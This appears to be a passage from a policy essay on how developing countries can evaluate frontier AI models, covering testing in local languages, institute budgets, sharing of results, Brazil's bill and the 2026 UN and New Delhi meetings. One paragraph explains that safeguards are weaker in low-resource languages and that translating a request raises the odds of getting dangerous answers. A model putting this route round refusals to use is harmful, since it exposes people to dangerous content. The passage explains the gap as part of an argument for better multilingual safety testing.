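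Priorities are also in dispute. Dias notes that in the poorest countries, hunger and ethnic violence naturally come before testing AI. Southeast Asian countries face AI-assisted fraud, and Pacific island states are particularly concerned about environmental damage and the rights of indigenous peoples over their data. Their officials find few foreign rules written for these problems. LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and only 7% from Latin America and Africa.

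A compute threshold would do little about most of these problems. The United Nations panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in local languages on an East African mobile-money platform. A small model is probably enough for such a scam, and defenders of compute thresholds accept that such harms need other rules.

But developing countries can't ignore frontier models either. The panel considers these countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to resist an attack and recover from it. The best downloadable models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a poorly defended bank in Lagos could face attacks at the level of today's frontier models within the year. Nigeria's government therefore benefits if someone tests frontier models early, though it needn't run the tests itself or write its own compute threshold.

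### Testing in more languages

Of these three measures, experts concerned with developing countries discuss evaluation most often. Countries can test models even if they can't build them, and the same staff can test for the ability to assist fraud now and for more dangerous abilities later.

Podar, Baffour and colleagues addressed *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* to governments before the Paris summit of February 2025. They belong to national branches of the youth organisation Encode, mostly in developing countries. They asked richer countries to help set up AI safety institutes in the global South, starting with a feasibility study within six months. They also called for safety reports before a model is deployed and for joint evaluations across continents.

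Podar and colleagues argue that if rules differ between countries, companies will take their riskiest products to the countries with the weakest ones. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poor ones, until the Basel Convention restricted the trade. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer usually serves the same model to everybody, but it fits better when a model's safeguards work in some languages and not in others.

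According to the United Nations panel, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English. This also affects countries where people don't speak those languages, because anyone can translate a request. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for dangerous instructions in English and 90% in another language. If each attempt is independent, a user needs about 69 attempts in English for an even chance of getting an answer, but only seven in the other language. A developer that tests refusals only in English can therefore overestimate a model's safety everywhere.

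Adapting a test takes much more than translation. Dias describes how Indian researchers revised a widely used set of questions about social bias, which covered race, religion and gender but not caste. They reviewed the questions by hand, changing or removing some and adding others. People then checked whether the questions made sense in India. Human translators corrected machine translations of the questions into seven Indian languages, and the researchers had to devise new scores before they could test any model. Another Indian group, Tattle, worked with social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse to write about 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

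Nobody could do this for every language. India alone has 22 official languages, and estimates for Africa range from 1,500 to 3,000. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that just over 1,000 of the world's languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. Tests of dangerous requests could sensibly start with languages in which a model is capable but its safeguards are weak, since those are the most useful to an attacker.

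The Indian projects measured bias and harmful speech, which are risks their users encounter every day. That experience would help with translating other safety tests, but not with judging whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

### Money, chips and staff

For her report, Dias interviewed 20 people who test AI systems or assess the companies behind them in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. Twenty people are too few to represent three regions, but government budgets support their complaints about limited resources. The table compares these budgets with the $1.9 million cost of the biology trial described earlier.

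| Government | Allocation, millions of dollars | Biology trials it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | 1 |
| Brazil | 7 | 3 |
| Canada | 36.5 | 19 |
| European Union | 51 | 26 |
| Britain | 65 | 34 |
| United States | 82 | 43 |

The comparison is rough because the Indian and Brazilian figures are initial allocations for trust and safety, while the others are what AI safety institutes received in 2025. Still, the difference is too large for definitions to explain.

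Basic tests are affordable for a government. Researchers at Stanford University tested 30 language models on 42 kinds of task. They paid about $38,000 for access to the closed models, which is 2% of India's allocation but more than many university groups could afford. They also needed about 19,500 hours of chip time for the open models. That would take more than three months on eight chips, a number within the range that Dias gives as a minimum for testing medium to large models. Many testers in developing countries don't have eight suitable chips, and renting the most powerful ones from Google can cost $64,000 a month.

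Tests of dangerous abilities need far more tokens. The whole Stanford exercise used about 12 billion. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt in its longer hacking tests, so 12 billion would cover about 240 attempts, or ten attempts by one model at each of 24 tasks. A small institute can therefore test knowledge and language broadly, but it soon runs out of money when testing for frontier risks. This problem will get worse if newer models keep gaining more from extra tokens.

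Funding alone isn't enough, because trained people leave for better-paid jobs in rich countries. Privacy laws can also make testing harder. An AI research centre in Kenya had to use expensive techniques to assess safety without moving personal data, although Dias thinks that removing identifying details could have given equivalent protection for a fraction of the cost. One interviewee said that companies in developing countries mostly commission tests when they have foreign clients and must meet foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. If so, the Act is already helping these countries gain some of the testing experience they need.

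Dias recommends that countries begin with what they can manage. Where testing a model is too difficult, officials could check a company's procedures and the qualifications of its testers. This is a poor substitute for testing, since a well-organised company can still release a dangerous model, but a small agency can do it. For testing, free software such as UK AISI's Inspect saves officials from writing their own. Dias also advises testing finished applications as well as models, because developers in these countries often build on open models from abroad and can introduce new faults.

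In a larger trial of application testing in Singapore, a government agency and a foundation paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers. They found that the acceptable error rate depends on the use, and is much lower in a clinic than in customer service. This favours letting each country set its own pass marks for applications. It has little bearing on models that might help build weapons, for which the acceptable rate hardly depends on the country.

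### Using other countries' results

A government that can't test frontier models could still read another government's test results. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, New York University scholars Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose a common framework for evaluating these models. They want the UN's scientific panel and national regulators to develop shared test methods, risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Their description doesn't specify whether the thresholds would be based on compute or test results.

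They also propose a minimum standard for documentation, which countries could use to recognise one another's procedures. This would provide some of the benefits of a shared registry. If every developer had to publish the same basic facts, a ministry in Accra that lacks the leverage to demand this information on its own could still read what a ministry in Brussels reads.

Cost is the best argument for sharing model evaluations. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU's finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. If 150 governments each paid $2 million to evaluate the same model, they would spend $300 million, mostly to repeat one another's work.

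It is hard to decide how much of a risk evaluation to share. As with a registry, a summary would be safer than a full account of the attacks that defeated a model's safeguards, and would probably be enough for most purposes. A small country could use the summary to warn its banks or keep the model out of its hospitals, though not to stop a release in California.

Shared results would also leave poorer countries dependent on what the testers choose to test. An American institute, for example, may see no reason to test in Amharic. Countries that rely on the results would need some say over what the testers look for, and few have it now. Dias counts Kenya as the only developing country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, using the International Monetary Fund's classification, which treats Singapore as advanced. India and China have their own institutes or agencies but were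 outside the network when she wrote.

### Brazil's bill and the New Delhi summit

Brazil's bill 2338/2023, still a proposal when Dias wrote in early 2026, would require risk and impact assessments for different categories of AI system. Regulators could accredit the professionals who carry out assessments and promote good practice in certification. Such a law can cover a Brazilian hospital or bank that uses a foreign model, whereas a compute threshold for developers would not. Accreditation also fits the experts' preference for third-party checks in the OECD survey, but it would work only if Brazil had enough assessors to accredit.

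India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which gave it a chance to influence many governments at once. It was the first of the international AI summits to take place in a developing country. A policy brief from the South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, reports that 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration by March. The declaration's seven themes range from sharing AI resources to "secure and trusted AI".

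The summit's contribution to evaluation was the Trusted AI Commons, a framework for collecting technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. Leading AI companies and Indian developers also voluntarily committed to study how people use AI in practice and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. The companies are to report their progress through existing schemes, such as the voluntary one the G7 countries started in Hiroshima.

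The South Centre lists no compute threshold or model registry among the outcomes. Computing power did come up in New Delhi, but as something developing countries want more of. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI promotes access to basic AI resources. Officials who are trying to obtain chips for their universities have little reason to use a summit to discuss compute thresholds for reporting.

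The declaration has much broader support than any statement from the expert dialogues, but it calls for less. The South Centre itself describes the language as aspirational. A company could keep its promise on languages by checking that its model writes good Swahili, without checking whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili. Because the summit emphasizes adopting AI, Dias is also unsure what it will do for testing in developing countries.

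### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has given developing countries a larger role in assessing the evidence. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Twenty-one of them come from countries the UN classifies as developing, including eight from Africa and two from China. Almost no Africans signed the IDAIS statements or took part in the largest recent expert survey. The panel's list gives each member's country but not their workplace, so some of the 21 may work in rich countries.

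The United Nations panel's job is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, so it is unlikely to recommend a particular threshold. Its July report criticizes current evaluation practice because companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk levels, but they define those levels themselves. To build capacity, the panel suggests national and regional safety institutes and the loan of technical staff to regulators. It adds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff they need.

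Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three legal scholars. The UN General Assembly had set up the Dialogue for exchanging views, not negotiating, so it could not have adopted compute thresholds, model registration or risk evaluation.

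The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the panel's work on governance. He said that the uneven distribution of infrastructure and frontier models had left developing countries without enough capacity to carry out technical assessments, audit safety and set standards. The Chinese-language report from Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, adds that he praised China's help with this through the UN. His description of the gap agrees with Dias's, though the two come from very different institutions.

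The official statements showed less agreement about what AI governance is for. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Uruguay is a developing country, and Japan also left human rights out of its statement, so the division doesn't simply follow wealth. Participants often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security.

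They did share an interest in universal access to AI and in being able to govern the conditions of that access. This is close to the argument Abungu and colleagues expected developing countries to make, but a country can want access to AI and still support limits on the most dangerous models. Countries that host data centres might agree to report large training runs in return for computing time and test results. This would give them a reason to enforce rules that otherwise mainly protect other people's interests.

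The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first full report that year. Neither will pay for testers, and Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. In New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. If the fund raised that amount, spending 1% of it on evaluation would provide $30 million, 15 times India's initial allocation.
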